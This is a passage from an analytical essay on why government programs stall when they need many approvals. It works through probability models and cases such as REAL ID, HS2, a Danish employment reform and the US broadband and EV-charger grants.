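Refusals can also build momentum. Suppose that each refusal doubles the chance of the next one, starting from 20 percent. After three refusals in a row, a manager is certain to be refused again. The chance that the first three requests are all refused is 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.80, or 6.4 percent, compared with 0.8 percent if the answers were independent. Persistence can make such a run worse, because each new request may bring another public refusal.

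One such run occurred with REAL ID in the United States. A 2005 federal law set national standards for state driver's licenses and required states to link their records to national databases. In January 2007 the Maine legislature passed a resolution against it, by 137 to 4 in the House and unanimously in the Senate, according to *Maine Becomes First State to Reject Flawed Real ID Act*, a statement by the ACLU, a civil liberties group that had campaigned against the law. Truthdig's *States Revolt Against ID Law* reported that lawmakers in six more states had also balked within a week. Insurance Journal (2008) reported that six states passed laws that year refusing to comply, and a dozen more approved resolutions asking Congress to pay the full cost or repeal the act.

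Maine may have helped set off the protest, as Bangor Daily News (2022) reports, but the states also shared a reason to refuse. The proposed rules would have cost them an estimated $14.6 billion, and legislators elsewhere had their own privacy worries. Some of them were probably already moving toward the same position, since a week is little time to be persuaded by Maine. Whether refusals come together because of influence or a common cause makes no difference to the odds, but it matters a good deal for tactics. If Maine influenced the others, winning it over early might have prevented the revolt, but if cost and privacy were the cause, only a change in the rules would have helped.

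In January 2008 the federal government changed the rules, giving states nearly five extra years and cutting the estimated cost to $3.9 billion. By April, all fifty-six states and other jurisdictions had either complied or applied for an extension, according to *All Aboard* (Stimson, Carafano and Salmon, 2008). The ACLU had argued that the scheme would be pointless if even one state stayed out, because its premise was a single uniform system. If so, every state's clearance would have been necessary, as the multiplicative model assumes. But by giving states more time, the government kept the program going for years while many of them stayed out.

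This does not amount to fifty-six agreements, however, because a state that asks for an extension has agreed only to put off the question. Fox News reports that by 2009 at least twenty-five states had enacted legislation opposing the act. The federal government extended the deadline several more times, which Governing attributes to states' objections, slow rule-making and the COVID-19 pandemic. The original deadline was May 2008, and enforcement at airports began in May 2025. Kaste (2025) reported that even then Maine had just asked for another delay, because only about a quarter of its licenses met the standard. The episode supports Bowen in that a cascade of refusals did not end the program, but a seventeen-year delay is hard to call a success for persistence.

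REAL ID also shows a limit of the game against nature as a model. States that refused in 2007 got more time and a cheaper program in 2008. Anyone who watched this could learn that refusing at first brings better terms. If participants expect a manager to return with a better offer, fewer of them will agree at the first request, or perhaps at the second. In the table above, a fall in p from 0.80 to 0.50 reduces the chance of success with four attempts from 0.89 to 0.01. A manager known for always asking again could do worse than one who rarely does, at least if there is a deadline.

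### Settling for less

Policy reduction means splitting or shrinking a program so that parts can succeed without the whole. A single program that needs seventy clearances, again with a 95 percent chance each, has a 3 percent chance of success. If designers divide it into seven separate projects with ten clearances each, each project has a 60 percent chance. On average four of the seven will succeed, and the chance that at least one will is 99.8 percent. The chance of completing all seven is still 3 percent, and the only difference is that the government now gets something for partial success.

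If p is 0.80, the same division gives each project only an 11 percent chance of success, and there is a 45 percent chance that all of them fail. Smaller projects would help, but there is a limit to how small a project can be, because a building still needs land, money and a tenant.

The choice between packaging, which ties clearances together, and reduction, which separates them, depends mainly on whether the parts are useful alone. If they are, separate projects limit the damage that one opponent can do. If they are not, completing only some of them produces no useful result, and the manager would do better to bargain over them together. Zeckhauser also considered phased implementation, a compromise in which a government spreads a measure and its costs over several years. A phased program can stop early, so it is important to know what each phase would be worth if the next one never came.

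Britain had the same problem with HS2, a high-speed railway whose Phase 1 was to link London and Birmingham and whose later phases were to continue north, to Manchester among other places. In October 2023 the prime minister cancelled the northern phases because of rising costs, not because a clearance was missing. By March 2024, the program had spent £30.1 billion in 2019 prices, including £27.8 billion on Phase 1, according to the National Audit Office's *HS2* (2024). BBC's *HS2 now offers 'very poor value for money', MPs warn* describes a parliamentary committee's finding that the government accepted that Phase 1 alone would not be value for money, because its total costs significantly outweighed its benefits.

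The Department for Transport still judged it better to finish Phase 1 than to cancel it. According to Railnews' *HS2 now ‘very poor value for money’, says MPs’ report* (2024), the department left out the £23 billion already spent and counted avoiding about £11 billion in remediation costs as a benefit of finishing. This is defensible, since nobody can get the £23 billion back and cancellation would have made the remediation necessary. But it means that a half-built project can pass a test it would have failed before construction began. The Independent quotes a complaint that the country was "locked into the costly completion of a curtailed rump".

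Reducing a program is therefore much safer before spending starts, when a designer can compare the smaller version with doing nothing and reject it if it isn't worth having. Once construction is under way, the alternative is an expensive cancellation, and even a poor remainder may look worth finishing. In 1966 EDA could have asked whether it wanted an aircraft hangar in Oakland without a training plan for the people it hoped to employ there. The answer would probably have been no, and the agency might have settled the training plan before it promised the hangar.

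## Whether the model describes real programs

Bowen's tactics improve the odds of success within a model that treats implementation as a set of chances. Alexander questioned the model itself. After testing how far its result moved when the inputs changed and reviewing the evidence for its probabilities, he concluded that the "proof" of likely failure depends on the model's assumptions and computations, that the probability estimates have no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special case of implementation.

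With seventy clearances, raising p from just 0.95 to 0.96 doubles the chance of success, from 2.8 percent to 5.7 percent. No manager could tell from experience whether an office approves 95 requests in a hundred or 96.

Measuring p well enough would take an unrealistic amount of evidence. An office that agrees 95 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of granting twenty requests in a row, and one that agrees 99 percent of the time has an 82 percent chance, so a streak of twenty is compatible with either rate. Yet over seventy clearances, the chance of success is 3 percent at the lower rate and 49 percent at the higher. Being reasonably confident that the rate was at least 99 percent would take about 300 approvals without a refusal, and few programs need the same approval from one office 300 times. Alexander's references include a catalog of health risks and a guide to risk for multinational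 investors, so he seems to have looked well outside public administration for comparable figures.

Another way to test the model is to look at program results instead of estimating p. O'Toole (2004), in *The Theory–Practice Issue in Policy Implementation Research*, calls the pessimistic conclusion "patently in conflict" with abundant evidence that programs succeed much more often than the calculation allows. If programs with dozens of clearances regularly open, the formula or its inputs must be wrong, even if nobody can say which. The objection is strong, but it depends on what O'Toole counts as success. Some observers would count a program that opened in reduced form after three rounds of bargaining as a success, while others would call it a failure.

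Alexander's special case is presumably a fixed plan that passes through separate offices, each of which can stop it, roughly like an application for a building permit. Many public efforts work differently. In corporatist systems, for example, a government negotiates with the main business and labor organizations before it adopts a policy. O'Toole cites evidence from several countries that such systems are slower to adopt new policies but have an easier time implementing them. Someone who started counting clearances at adoption would find few, because the participants would already have given most of them. The total risk of failure may be no lower than elsewhere, since a policy can also fail in the earlier negotiations, but that would not count as a failure of implementation.

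War is a different kind of exception because armies make up for inefficient implementation by using people and materials with enormous extravagance, as Hill and Hupe remark in *Implementing Public Policy* (2002). If a garrison needs one supply convoy and the army sends three, each with an even chance of arriving, the garrison gets its supplies 87.5 percent of the time. A civilian program with money to spare can do something similar by negotiating with two possible employers when it needs only one. O'Toole finds that researchers almost all agree that more resources improve the chance of success, though the multiplicative model has no term for resources.

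### How agencies depend on one another

Alexander also suggested that successful implementation may require organizations to depend on one another. This nearly reverses Pressman and Wildavsky's view, in which each organization that a program depends on is another that might refuse. An organization that needs nothing from the others has little reason to cooperate with them. World Airways kept negotiating with EDA for years, most likely because it wanted help paying for a hangar. HEW apparently needed nothing from World or the Port, and it lost nothing obvious by vetoing the training plan.

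The form of dependence may determine whether it helps or hurts. O'Toole and Montjoy (1984), in *Interorganizational Policy Implementation*, distinguish pooled, sequential and reciprocal dependence. A small imaginary program shows the difference. Four agencies are to protect children from old lead paint, and each has an 80 percent chance of doing its part, independently of the others.

Under pooled dependence, the agencies work separately and their results add up. For example, the health departments of four counties might each find and remove the paint in their own county. If one department fails, its county gets no help, but the other three can carry on. On average the program will reach 3.2 of the four counties, and it will reach none about once in 600 tries.

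Sequential dependence means that each agency needs what the previous one has produced. Suppose that in a single county, a clinic takes blood samples from children, a laboratory tests them, inspectors trace the paint in the homes of the affected children, and a housing department removes it. If each has an 80 percent chance of doing its part, the chance that all four do is 0.80⁴, or 41 percent, and in the other 59 percent of cases the paint stays on the walls. Pressman and Wildavsky's multiplication describes this arrangement.

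Under reciprocal dependence, each agency repeatedly relies on the others' work and adjusts to it. The inspectors choose neighborhoods from the clinic's results, the housing department hires crews according to what the inspectors expect to find, and parents bring their children to the clinic only if they see repairs follow. Suppose the four agencies must adjust to one another three times in a year, and each has an 80 percent chance of doing its part each time. All twelve adjustments must now succeed, so the program has only about a 7 percent chance of getting through the year.

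However, an agency that fails the others under this arrangement soon suffers too. The housing department would have idle crews, and the clinic would have empty waiting rooms. If this risk raises each agency's reliability to 98 percent per round, the program has a 78 percent chance of getting through the year. Reciprocal dependence does better than the sequential chain once reliability passes about 93 percent.

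| Form of dependence | All agencies do their part, with four agencies | With five agencies | What one failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 41% | 33% | One county's share |
| Sequential | 41% | 33% | The whole result |
| Reciprocal, 80% reliable per round | 7% | 4% | The joint work, from that round on |
| Reciprocal, 98% reliable per round | 78% | 74% | The joint work, from that round on |

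The pooled and sequential programs have the same chance of complete success, but that chance matters much only in the sequential program. Adding a fifth agency helps the pooled program, because it brings in another county and raises the expected number of counties served from 3.2 to 4, but it hurts the sequential program by adding another step that can fail. A planner therefore can't tell much about risk from the number of agencies or clearances without knowing which agencies depend on one another.

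The Oakland program contained all three forms. The marine terminal, the business loans and the health center were mostly pooled, since each could be useful without the others. The steps from a finished hangar to training to a job were sequential. The dealings between EDA and World were reciprocal, and they show that mutual need does not guarantee cooperation. O'Toole uses game theory to point out that participants who understand their situation perfectly can still arrive at a result that is worse for all of them, because each fears being exploited by the others. In the dispute over hiring terms, EDA and World each guarded against the other, and the building both wanted was years late.

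O'Toole adds that in such situations a small change in what one participant wants can greatly change the joint result. This is encouraging for a mediator, but it makes prediction harder, because an observer would have to know the participants' preferences quite exactly.

O'Toole and Montjoy attribute some of the trouble between organizations to a lack of attention to coordination and a lack of incentives for it. They write that a unit set up to coordinate a policy might reduce these problems but might also fragment the structure further. EDA's task force in Oakland was roughly such a unit, but it could not change the other organizations' incentives.

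### Splitting a plan into too many stages

Anyone can make a plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a reasonable-sounding chance of success. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. The main example in the wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast that Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall.

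By late March, Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets put his chance of nomination at 75 percent. Silver's figures implied at most 25 percent, because they gave Trump no more than a 50 percent chance at each of the two remaining stages. According to the entry, a low estimate may have been reasonable in advance, since the nomination surprised many people. Silver's mistake was probably to keep the odds that low for a candidate who had already passed four stages he was expected to fail.

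In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes the three faults that Yudkowsky saw in such estimates. People estimate each stage's probability from the starting point and multiply the results, when each estimate should assume that all the earlier stages succeeded. They forget that there may be another way to reach the goal. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so the overall probability shrinks with every stage they add.

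Pressman and Wildavsky avoided the last of these faults because they assumed high rates of agreement. But high rates give little protection. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a forum post, explains that a slight underestimate can do the same damage if it recurs often enough. If participants in Oakland agreed 97 percent of the time and an analyst assumed 95 percent, the analyst would estimate the program's chance of success at 3 percent when it was 12 percent.

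Ignoring earlier successes is a more serious fault for the seventy clearances, and it matters even if no participant influences another. Suppose half of all programs are well placed, with a 99 percent chance at each clearance, and half are badly placed, with a 91 percent chance. Nobody can tell at the outset which kind a program is. The average chance per clearance is 95 percent, but the chance of getting all seventy is about 25 percent, nine times what the formula gives for a uniform 95 percent. Nearly all the successes come from the well-placed half.

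Now suppose the program gets its first twenty clearances. A well-placed program does this 82 percent of the time and a badly placed one only 15 percent, so this program now has an 84 percent chance of being well placed. Its chance of getting the remaining fifty is about 51 percent. Someone who kept multiplying by 0.95 would put it at 8 percent. A manager should therefore revise the estimate as answers come in, including downward if the early answers are bad.

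This is hard to do in imagination, before any answers exist. Kaufman concedes this and says it is a reason to take such predictions less seriously, but he still defends the method. Yudkowsky had attacked his estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, knew of no other route with a significant chance, and had wanted the answer to be favorable. However, his first version included so many categories of "other" problems that they alone implied a 75 percent chance of failure.

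Kaufman's best evidence comes from businesses, which commonly multiply estimates for each step between a customer's first contact and a purchase. He says these forecasts do pretty well, and much better than guessing the final figure directly. But a business can watch thousands of customers go through the same steps and correct a bad estimate within weeks, while Oakland had one training plan and one hangar. The comparison supports multiplying estimates when someone has measured the rates, and Alexander found that nobody had measured them for implementation.

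Careful conditioning may not remove the bias. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying stage probabilities gives systematically low answers even when the probabilities are conditional, but expresses only modest confidence, about 75 percent, that this is largely right. Settling the matter would require comparing a set of past estimates with what happened.

The opposite mistake is to judge a chain of events more likely than its least likely event. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, and it is easy to make because a detailed story often sounds more believable than a bare claim. The claim that World Airways will hire the long-term unemployed sounds less plausible than a story in which the Port builds a hangar, World expands its business there, EDA arranges training, and World then hires the trainees. But the story can't be more likely than the claim, because it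 includes the claim and three other events that might not happen. If the training plan had a 40 percent chance of approval, the whole story had at most a 40 percent chance of coming true, however enthusiastic people were about the other steps.

Backup plans can produce the same overconfidence. If a manager lists ten ways to fill the hangar and gives each an independent 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 89 percent. If each really has a 5 percent chance, that falls to 40 percent. The calculations that favor persistence have the same form, so generous guesses about the chance that a second or third request will succeed can make almost any program look safe.

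Officials announcing a program are more likely to tell the detailed story, and critics are more likely to list the stages. Dividing a plan into steps still seems worthwhile, because it reveals requirements that nobody has yet arranged to meet. As Kaufman says, it also helps with the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do. The overall probability, found by multiplying the estimates for each step, deserves less trust than the list of steps. If it comes to 3 percent, and a third of similar programs have worked, the planner should probably look for optional steps or estimates that are too low.

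### What counts as success

All these calculations estimate the chance of success but do not define success. Pressman and Wildavsky assumed that a policy contains both goals and the means of achieving them, and that implementing it means carrying out what has already been decided. Hill and Hupe therefore class their approach as top-down, meaning that it judges what happens locally by what the center intended, so any departure from the design looks like a shortfall.

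The more links there are between intentions and results, the less likely implementation is to match the original policy. Hupe calls this the thesis of incongruent implementation. It is narrower than the claim that programs fail, because a long series of agreements could make an exact match almost impossible and still leave a good chance of a useful result.

A plan can be much more likely to survive in a useful form than to survive unchanged. Suppose that at each of thirty decision points there is a 10 percent chance that somebody changes the plan, and that one change in ten ruins it. The plan will come through unchanged 4 percent of the time and in some useful form 74 percent of the time. Someone who judges the program by its fidelity to the plan could therefore think it is failing while someone who judges it by results thinks it is doing well.

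Wildavsky moved some way toward judging by results. Hill and Hupe note that he backed away somewhat from the top-down view in a second edition, written after Pressman's death, though they think the book as a whole is still top-down. The later chapters describe implementation as evolution and as mutual adaptation. If implementation is evolution, people keep changing a policy as they find out what works and as circumstances shift. In mutual adaptation, a local agency changes the program to suit its staff and clients, and also changes its own habits to suit the program.

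One argument for adaptation is that a legislature can't foresee every local condition, and the staff who deal with the public learn things that nobody knew when the law passed. Laws are also often vague because their supporters disagreed. Hupe and Hill (2016), in *And the rest is implementation*, object to treating implementation as whatever remains to be done after the real decisions. They argue that researchers who take this view pay too little attention to ambiguity and conflict, and so can only partly explain disappointing results. They think that studying how public employees deal with citizens at street level can explain more.

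Defenders of fidelity reply that voters elected the legislators and not the staff. In O'Toole's account, they see local rewriting of a policy as a hijacking of democratic principle. The American South in the civil rights era strongly supports their case, because many local officials there would have rewritten desegregation policy so that it had no effect. O'Toole cites it as a case where central rules, oversight and the threat of sanctions suited the task. He finds the bottom-up approach more useful for international agreements, which have no central authority to enforce them, and for countries whose central regulators are weak. He doubts that research can settle which standard is right, since the two sides disagree about who ought to decide.

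Adaptation also needs some limit, because otherwise no program can fail. Even an agency that spent its whole budget on offices could be said to have adapted. A reasonable test is whether the changed program still serves the people and the purpose for which the legislature paid, and whether it does so better than the available alternatives. Evaluators could still disagree about many cases, but they could conclude that some programs had failed.

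The choice of standard has political consequences. O'Toole interviewed several of President Reagan's appointees in the 1980s and found them enthusiastic about implementation research because they expected it to reveal more failures and so build support for smaller government. Eugene Bardach, another early scholar of implementation, studied what O'Toole calls a largely successful case and still ended by advising people to expect less of government.

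A school-building program in Australia shows how much an evaluation can depend on which goal the evaluator picks. The national government spent 14.7 billion Australian dollars on the program during the global financial crisis, both to improve schools and to support the economy. McKenzie and Althaus, in *Beyond the brick wall of policy implementation*, say that observers came to treat it as a classic failure, although the country avoided a recession and the program was central to the government's response. They blame a habit of sorting programs into successes and failures, which they trace to Pressman and Wildavsky. Their example is suggestive but incomplete, since a country can avoid a recession for many reasons. Still, a stimulus program has to spend quickly, and judging it only by the cost of each classroom ignores that.

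### The Oakland verdict under each standard

The Oakland program failed by the standard of EDA's 1966 promise of 3,000 jobs, since the usual count fell far short of that number. O'Toole, plainly using this standard, writes that the program had "almost no useful outcomes".

Whether EDA did what Congress intended is less certain. Its general purpose was to attract private employers to depressed places, while the promise of jobs for the long-term unemployed belonged to the Oakland program. If the Port's later figure of more than 5,000 jobs was even half right, and the public works brought a good share of them, the terminal and the industrial park did much of what Congress had paid for, though late. Many of the jobs may have gone to people who already had work. The book and the mayor disagree partly about the numbers and partly about which of these two policies EDA was supposed to carry out.

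Allowing for adaptation does less to make the hangar a success than one might expect. The softened contract with World and the company's weaker hiring plan of 1969 each took away something meant for the unemployed while keeping the building the company wanted. The contract change could count as a sensible adjustment to what an airline would sign, but a defender of adaptation could reasonably call these changes bad adaptations. The health center passes under every standard except the all-or-nothing one, and the training plan fails under all of them.

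## What studies of later programs found

Alexander complained that nobody had measured the probabilities in the multiplicative model. Later researchers did not measure them either, but they gathered data on many offices or programs at once, which is impossible in a study of one city.

### One Danish reform, two sets of staff

The closest comparison comes from Denmark. Under a 2002 national reform, "Putting More People into Work", employment offices were to get people into jobs quickly and rely less on training and financial support. The national Public Employment Service handled people with unemployment insurance, while the municipalities, which have their own elected councils and collect their own taxes, handled people without it. If a policy suffers much when it is handed to a separate organization, municipal staff should have followed the reform noticeably less than national staff did.

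Winter, Dinesen and May (2008), in *Implementation Regimes and Street-Level Bureaucrats*, surveyed 201 national caseworkers and 389 municipal ones in 2006, with response rates of 93 and 88 percent. They asked what each caseworker stressed when talking to clients, such as getting any job soon or improving their chances over a working life. They scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 being closest to the reform. National staff averaged 3.79 and municipal staff 3.70, a small gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation. The groups differed more at the top of the scale, where 33 percent of national caseworkers scored above 4, compared with 23 percent of municipal ones.

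National caseworkers also rated their own results higher than municipal caseworkers did, 7.5 out of 10 against 6.8. But municipal clients were harder to place in jobs, and when Winter and colleagues allowed for this, the difference fell to 0.03 points. The study used caseworkers' own ratings because data on actual jobs were not available for the period.

Attitudes seemed to matter more than which level of government employed the caseworkers. Caseworkers followed the reform more closely if they agreed with it, if their managers supported it, or if they paid close attention to rules. A one-point rise on any of these five-point scales went with about a tenth of a point more emphasis on jobs. After accounting for these attitudes, Winter and colleagues found no separate effect of the employer. But the calculation explained only 6 percent of the variation among caseworkers, and the estimate for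 the employer is imprecise. After allowing for the difficulty of the clients, it is compatible with anything from a 0.2-point advantage for the municipalities to a 0.3-point advantage for the national service.

Counting clearances does not fit this case well, because national law kept the municipalities from vetoing the reform. If one of them was lukewarm, its own clients got a weaker version and the rest of the country carried on, which is pooled dependence. The offices also already had staff and budgets, whereas the Oakland program had to put up buildings and find an employer. The study therefore tests whether an extra organization weakens a policy, and in Denmark it did so a little, if at all. The study does not show what happens when the extra organization can stop everything, as HEW did with the training plan.

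### Clear and unclear instructions

May (1993), in *Mandate design and implementation*, compared laws on land use and development in California, Florida, North Carolina, Texas and Washington. He found that a law did not need to be highly coherent to produce strong efforts at carrying it out, and that designers could strengthen those efforts by changing other features of the law. His comparison came close to testing whether a precise law helps joint action by leaving participants fewer questions to argue over afterward.

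He also found that a law's design could influence how hard officials worked more easily than their style of regulating, and that a conciliatory style was harder to foster than a legalistic one. The second finding may matter more for joint action, because a program that depends on many willing partners needs officials who can bargain, and bargaining seems to be what legislation is worst at producing. But the sample was only five states, and hard work by officials doesn't ensure that a program is completed, as the example of EDA's task force shows.

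Winter and colleagues cite Keiser and Meier's 1996 study of child support policies in the American states, along with May's research, as evidence that a policy depends heavily on the commitment of the organizations between the central government and the public.

Research on federal agencies is less favorable to vague laws. In *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, Chun and Rainey (2005) compared several kinds of goal ambiguity with federal employees' answers to a 2000 survey. Directive ambiguity is the leeway an agency has in turning its mission into specific actions, and evaluative ambiguity is its leeway in judging its own progress. Agencies with more of either scored lower on managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and quality of work. Agencies with less clear priorities among their goals also scored lower on managerial effectiveness.

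Later research used a different measure of performance, which helps because employees who are unhappy with an agency may describe everything about it as poor. *Extending the theory of goal ambiguity to programs* uses ratings from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, a questionnaire the federal government once used to rate its programs, and finds that programs with vaguer targets, timelines and evaluations performed worse. *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies* (Jung 2009) examined goal ambiguity and performance in agencies as well as programs. Programs earned credit on the questionnaire for having specific, measurable goals, so some of the link may be built into the ratings, although the program-level study reports taking possible biases into account.

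None of this research shows whether fewer participants would have helped. Vagueness probably makes agreement easier, because people will often sign a loose document when they would refuse a precise one. World Airways, for example, signed only after EDA had loosened the hiring terms. If vague goals are needed to win enough support, an agency with vague goals may perform badly and still be the only version the legislature would have created.

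### Forty-eight federal breakdowns

Paul Light, who studies government at New York University, examined 48 federal breakdowns since 2001 and worked back to their causes in *A Cascade of Breakdowns* (2015), a lecture to the American Political Science Association. The breakdowns include the failure to prevent the September 11 attacks, the slow response to Hurricane Katrina, the 2008 financial collapse and the launch of healthcare.gov, the website for buying health insurance.

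Light found the failures in Pew Research Center surveys that regularly asked Americans how closely they were following news stories. Of the more than 2,000 stories Pew had asked about since 2001, he kept those that concerned a breakdown in government policy or administration and that the public followed very or fairly closely. His list is therefore made up of famous failures, and would almost certainly leave out a grant program that ran four years late in one city.

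For each breakdown, Light read hearings, commission reports and newspaper investigations, and marked which of fifteen possible causes had contributed. He made 351 marks, an average of just over seven per breakdown.

| Class of cause | Marks | Most common cause in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 92 | Poor design (32) |
| Resources | 82 | Too few staff (31) |
| Organizational culture | 70 | Weak monitoring of implementation (29) |
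| Structure | 62 | Too many layers of management (26) |
| Leadership | 45 | Poor decisions (27) |

Light has no category for needing too many agreements. The closest are duplication and overlap among agencies, which he marked in 19 breakdowns, and overdependence on contractors, which he marked in 17. He also marked 31 for a high degree of difficulty in implementation, which could include joint action among other things. On this evidence, the number of participants is one of many sources of trouble, and probably a less common one than bad design or a shortage of people.

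Healthcare.gov is the case on his list that looks most like Oakland. Its launch in 2013 depended on 55 poorly coordinated outside vendors, and the responsible agency had waited almost seven years for a Senate-confirmed administrator. Congress did not help, because the House majority had promised to repeal the underlying law. The public remembers the site's failure at launch as a collapse, but it was also a delay, since engineers repaired the site within a few months.

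Light's marks are hard to interpret because there are so many of them. Fifteen causes and 48 breakdowns give 720 possible marks, and Light made nearly half of them. Before blaming a cause this common, we would need to know how often it is present when things go well. Perhaps most federal agencies, including the ones that work, have too few staff and too many layers of management. Light acknowledges that confident conclusions about causes require a list of successes for comparison, but he found only ten successes on Pew's list, among them two Mars landings and the killing of Osama bin Laden.

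The number of marks also rises with public attention. The eight breakdowns that the public followed most closely averaged almost eleven marks, and the six it followed least averaged about five. Light believes that complicated failures attract more interest, but he allows that public interest may instead lead to deeper investigations, which turn up more causes. Counts of clearances have the same problem. Researchers found seventy in Oakland partly because they looked so hard, and a program that nobody investigated might have needed just as many.

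Colleagues told Light his work was too negative and he should tell more success stories. He replied that breakdowns show what years of neglect have done to the government's ability to carry out its promises, and that they warn of further trouble. He also pointed out that he had begun with successes. In an earlier project he reduced 540 major laws passed between 1945 and 1999 to fifty endeavors, and 450 political scientists and historians rated how important, difficult and successful each had been. Rebuilding Europe after the Second World War came first overall.

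This answers the charge that he ignored successes, but it doesn't supply the missing comparison, because an endeavor that lasted for decades isn't comparable to a bad month at one agency. The earlier list is awkward for Pressman and Wildavsky because the respondents ranked the highway system third for success, and the interstate highways needed money from Washington, construction by every state, and land from many owners.

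### The broadband grants

A November 2021 infrastructure law created two programs with long lists of required approvals. The larger is the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, with $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places that lack it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, oversees it. Fifty-six states and territories choose the companies that build and own the networks.

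| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Congress passes the law |
| June 2023 | The Commerce Department sets each state's allocation |
| 2023 to 2025 | States propose rules, hear challenges over which addresses lack service, and start taking bids |
| June 2025 | NTIA changes the rules, and states take bids again |
| August 25, 2026 | NTIA approves the last of the 56 final plans |
| August 2026 onward | States sign contracts with the winning companies |
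| September 2026 | The first connections start to come online |
| Still ahead for many projects | Permits, railroad crossings, access to utility poles, environmental reviews |

The last plan came from Illinois, according to *All states and territories secure approvals from NTIA on BEAD final proposals* (Quinlan, 2026) and *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next* (Clark). *With all BEAD Plans Approved, States and Territories Set to Spend* (Neenan, 2026) puts approved construction spending at $18.2 billion for 3.79 million locations, or about $4,800 each. Fiber will serve 63 percent of the locations and satellites 22 percent. About half the budget, or about $21 billion, is left over, according to *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

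The last approval came 57 months after the law was passed. For the first 19 months, no state knew how much money it would have, largely because the law tied the allocations to new federal maps of internet coverage. That delay came from slow preparation, not from anyone's refusal. During the next two years, the states wrote plans, settled challenges and waited for reviews. This is the kind of delay Pressman and Wildavsky described, with many decision points one after another.

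The last 14 months followed a policy reversal. A new administration wanted lower costs and no preference for fiber, and its rules sent every state back to the bidding stage, including three whose final plans NTIA had already approved. The reversal caused nearly all the added delay for those three. Most of the others would have spent some of that time in review anyway, so we can't determine from the dates alone how much the reversal delayed them.

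The two kinds of delay are connected. The presidency changed hands 38 months after the law passed. If the states had signed their contracts by then, the new administration would have found it much harder to reopen the bidding. A program that needs years of approvals has to survive at least one election, and in this case the participant providing the money changed its mind.

Illinois persisted and got its clearance by accepting a smaller plan. NTIA kept sending the state's plan back, and the head of the agency, Arielle Roth, told a congressional hearing in June 2026 that the proposal "just didn't meet the mark" on efficiency. The approved version will spend $831 million, down from $990 million in the draft, and will connect 97,000 locations by fiber, down from more than 117,000.

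All fifty-six plans were eventually approved. If each had been given only one chance, with a 95 percent probability of approval, all of them would have passed less than 6 percent of the time. The program also did not need all fifty-six, since a state with an approved plan could go ahead without the others. Michigan signed contracts with 17 of its 29 chosen organizations the day after Illinois's plan was approved, and Clark lists Hawaii, Virginia and California among the states already building.

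The second round of bidding left money over, which counts in its favor. Some of the saving came from the drive to cut costs, and some came from buying satellite service, which is generally cheaper than fiber and which most people in the industry consider less advanced. The cuts were also very uneven, since Oregon may spend 85 percent of its original allocation on construction and Nebraska 11 percent. Whether the review was worth the extra year depends on how much better fiber is for a remote household, and on how much another year without a good connection harms that household.

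The electric cooperatives, which own many of the poles in rural areas, are more critical. Their trade association blames "delayed implementation, shifting guidance" and unrealistic funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FBA, Benton Pleased By New BEAD Round, Electric Co-ops Want ‘Course Correction’* (2026). The cooperatives also object to a January 2026 rule that would put their poles under federal terms, but their point about delay is hard to dismiss. They want NTIA to allow for cost increases caused by the program's delays.

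The next clearances are contracts, which raise almost the same problem as in Oakland. Broadband Breakfast's *Building BEAD* (2026) describes clauses that let a state reclaim all the money it has awarded, even when a network is nearly finished. Lenders dislike these clauses for the same reason that World Airways did. Some companies have withdrawn because a contract carried too much risk or because they could not get permission to cross private land. Others left because labor and fiber had become more expensive or another provider had already reached the area, neither of which resulted from an approval process.

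When a company leaves, the state tries to replace it. Officials have approached winners in neighboring areas, second-place bidders, satellite companies and even firms that never applied. EDA, by contrast, had no second airline for the hangar. If another participant can supply what the first one withheld, a refusal delays the project and may lower its quality, but doesn't end it.

NTIA has announced a further round for places that the first one missed. It will send each state a list of locations. States get 30 days to check the list and seven more to publish the result, companies and local governments get 30 days to challenge it, and states get another 30 to decide the challenges. Bidding follows, and then an NTIA review of about three months. *BEAD Enters Cleanup Phase With More Broadband Gaps to Fill* (Keith, 2026) quotes Carol Mattey, a former federal communications official, who expects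 the whole process to take about nine months. The checks before bidding add up to 97 days. Together with NTIA's review, they would take up roughly two-thirds of the nine months, even if nobody objected to anything.

Without these checks, the government might pay to connect homes that already have good service. But the checks take time, and NTIA will base each state's budget on average costs in its earlier plan, even though construction costs have risen since. That average also includes cheap satellite connections, while the remaining locations may be among the most expensive to reach. So a delay that seemed harmless could leave some of those locations without a bidder.

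### The highway chargers

The same law provided $5 billion over five years for electric vehicle chargers along major highways. Each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico had to submit a plan. The Federal Highway Administration had approved the first plans from all fifty-two by the end of September 2022, only ten months after the law passed.

Even so, the first station did not open until December 2023, in Ohio. Before then, the federal government had to issue technical standards, states had to choose contractors, and the contractors had to reach agreements with property owners and get power companies to connect the sites. These steps were clearances, or close to it. The chargers also had to meet rules on American manufacturing, and few factories were making chargers that did. That shortage would have delayed the stations even if every clearance had come immediately.

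In February 2025 the Highway Administration withdrew its guidance and suspended the approved plans, which stopped states from committing new money. A group of states sued. In June a federal judge ordered the agency to release money to fourteen of them, and in August the agency issued simpler rules. The states had already obtained a clearance and then lost it, as EDA did with World's hiring plan.

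Cutting federal approvals might have helped the broadband program a good deal, but it would have done little to bring the first charging station sooner. The charger program passed its main federal review faster than any of the broadband plans and still took more than two years to produce a station. A critic looking only at the totals could miss this difference and blame too many approvals for either program's delay.

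### A large program that started on time

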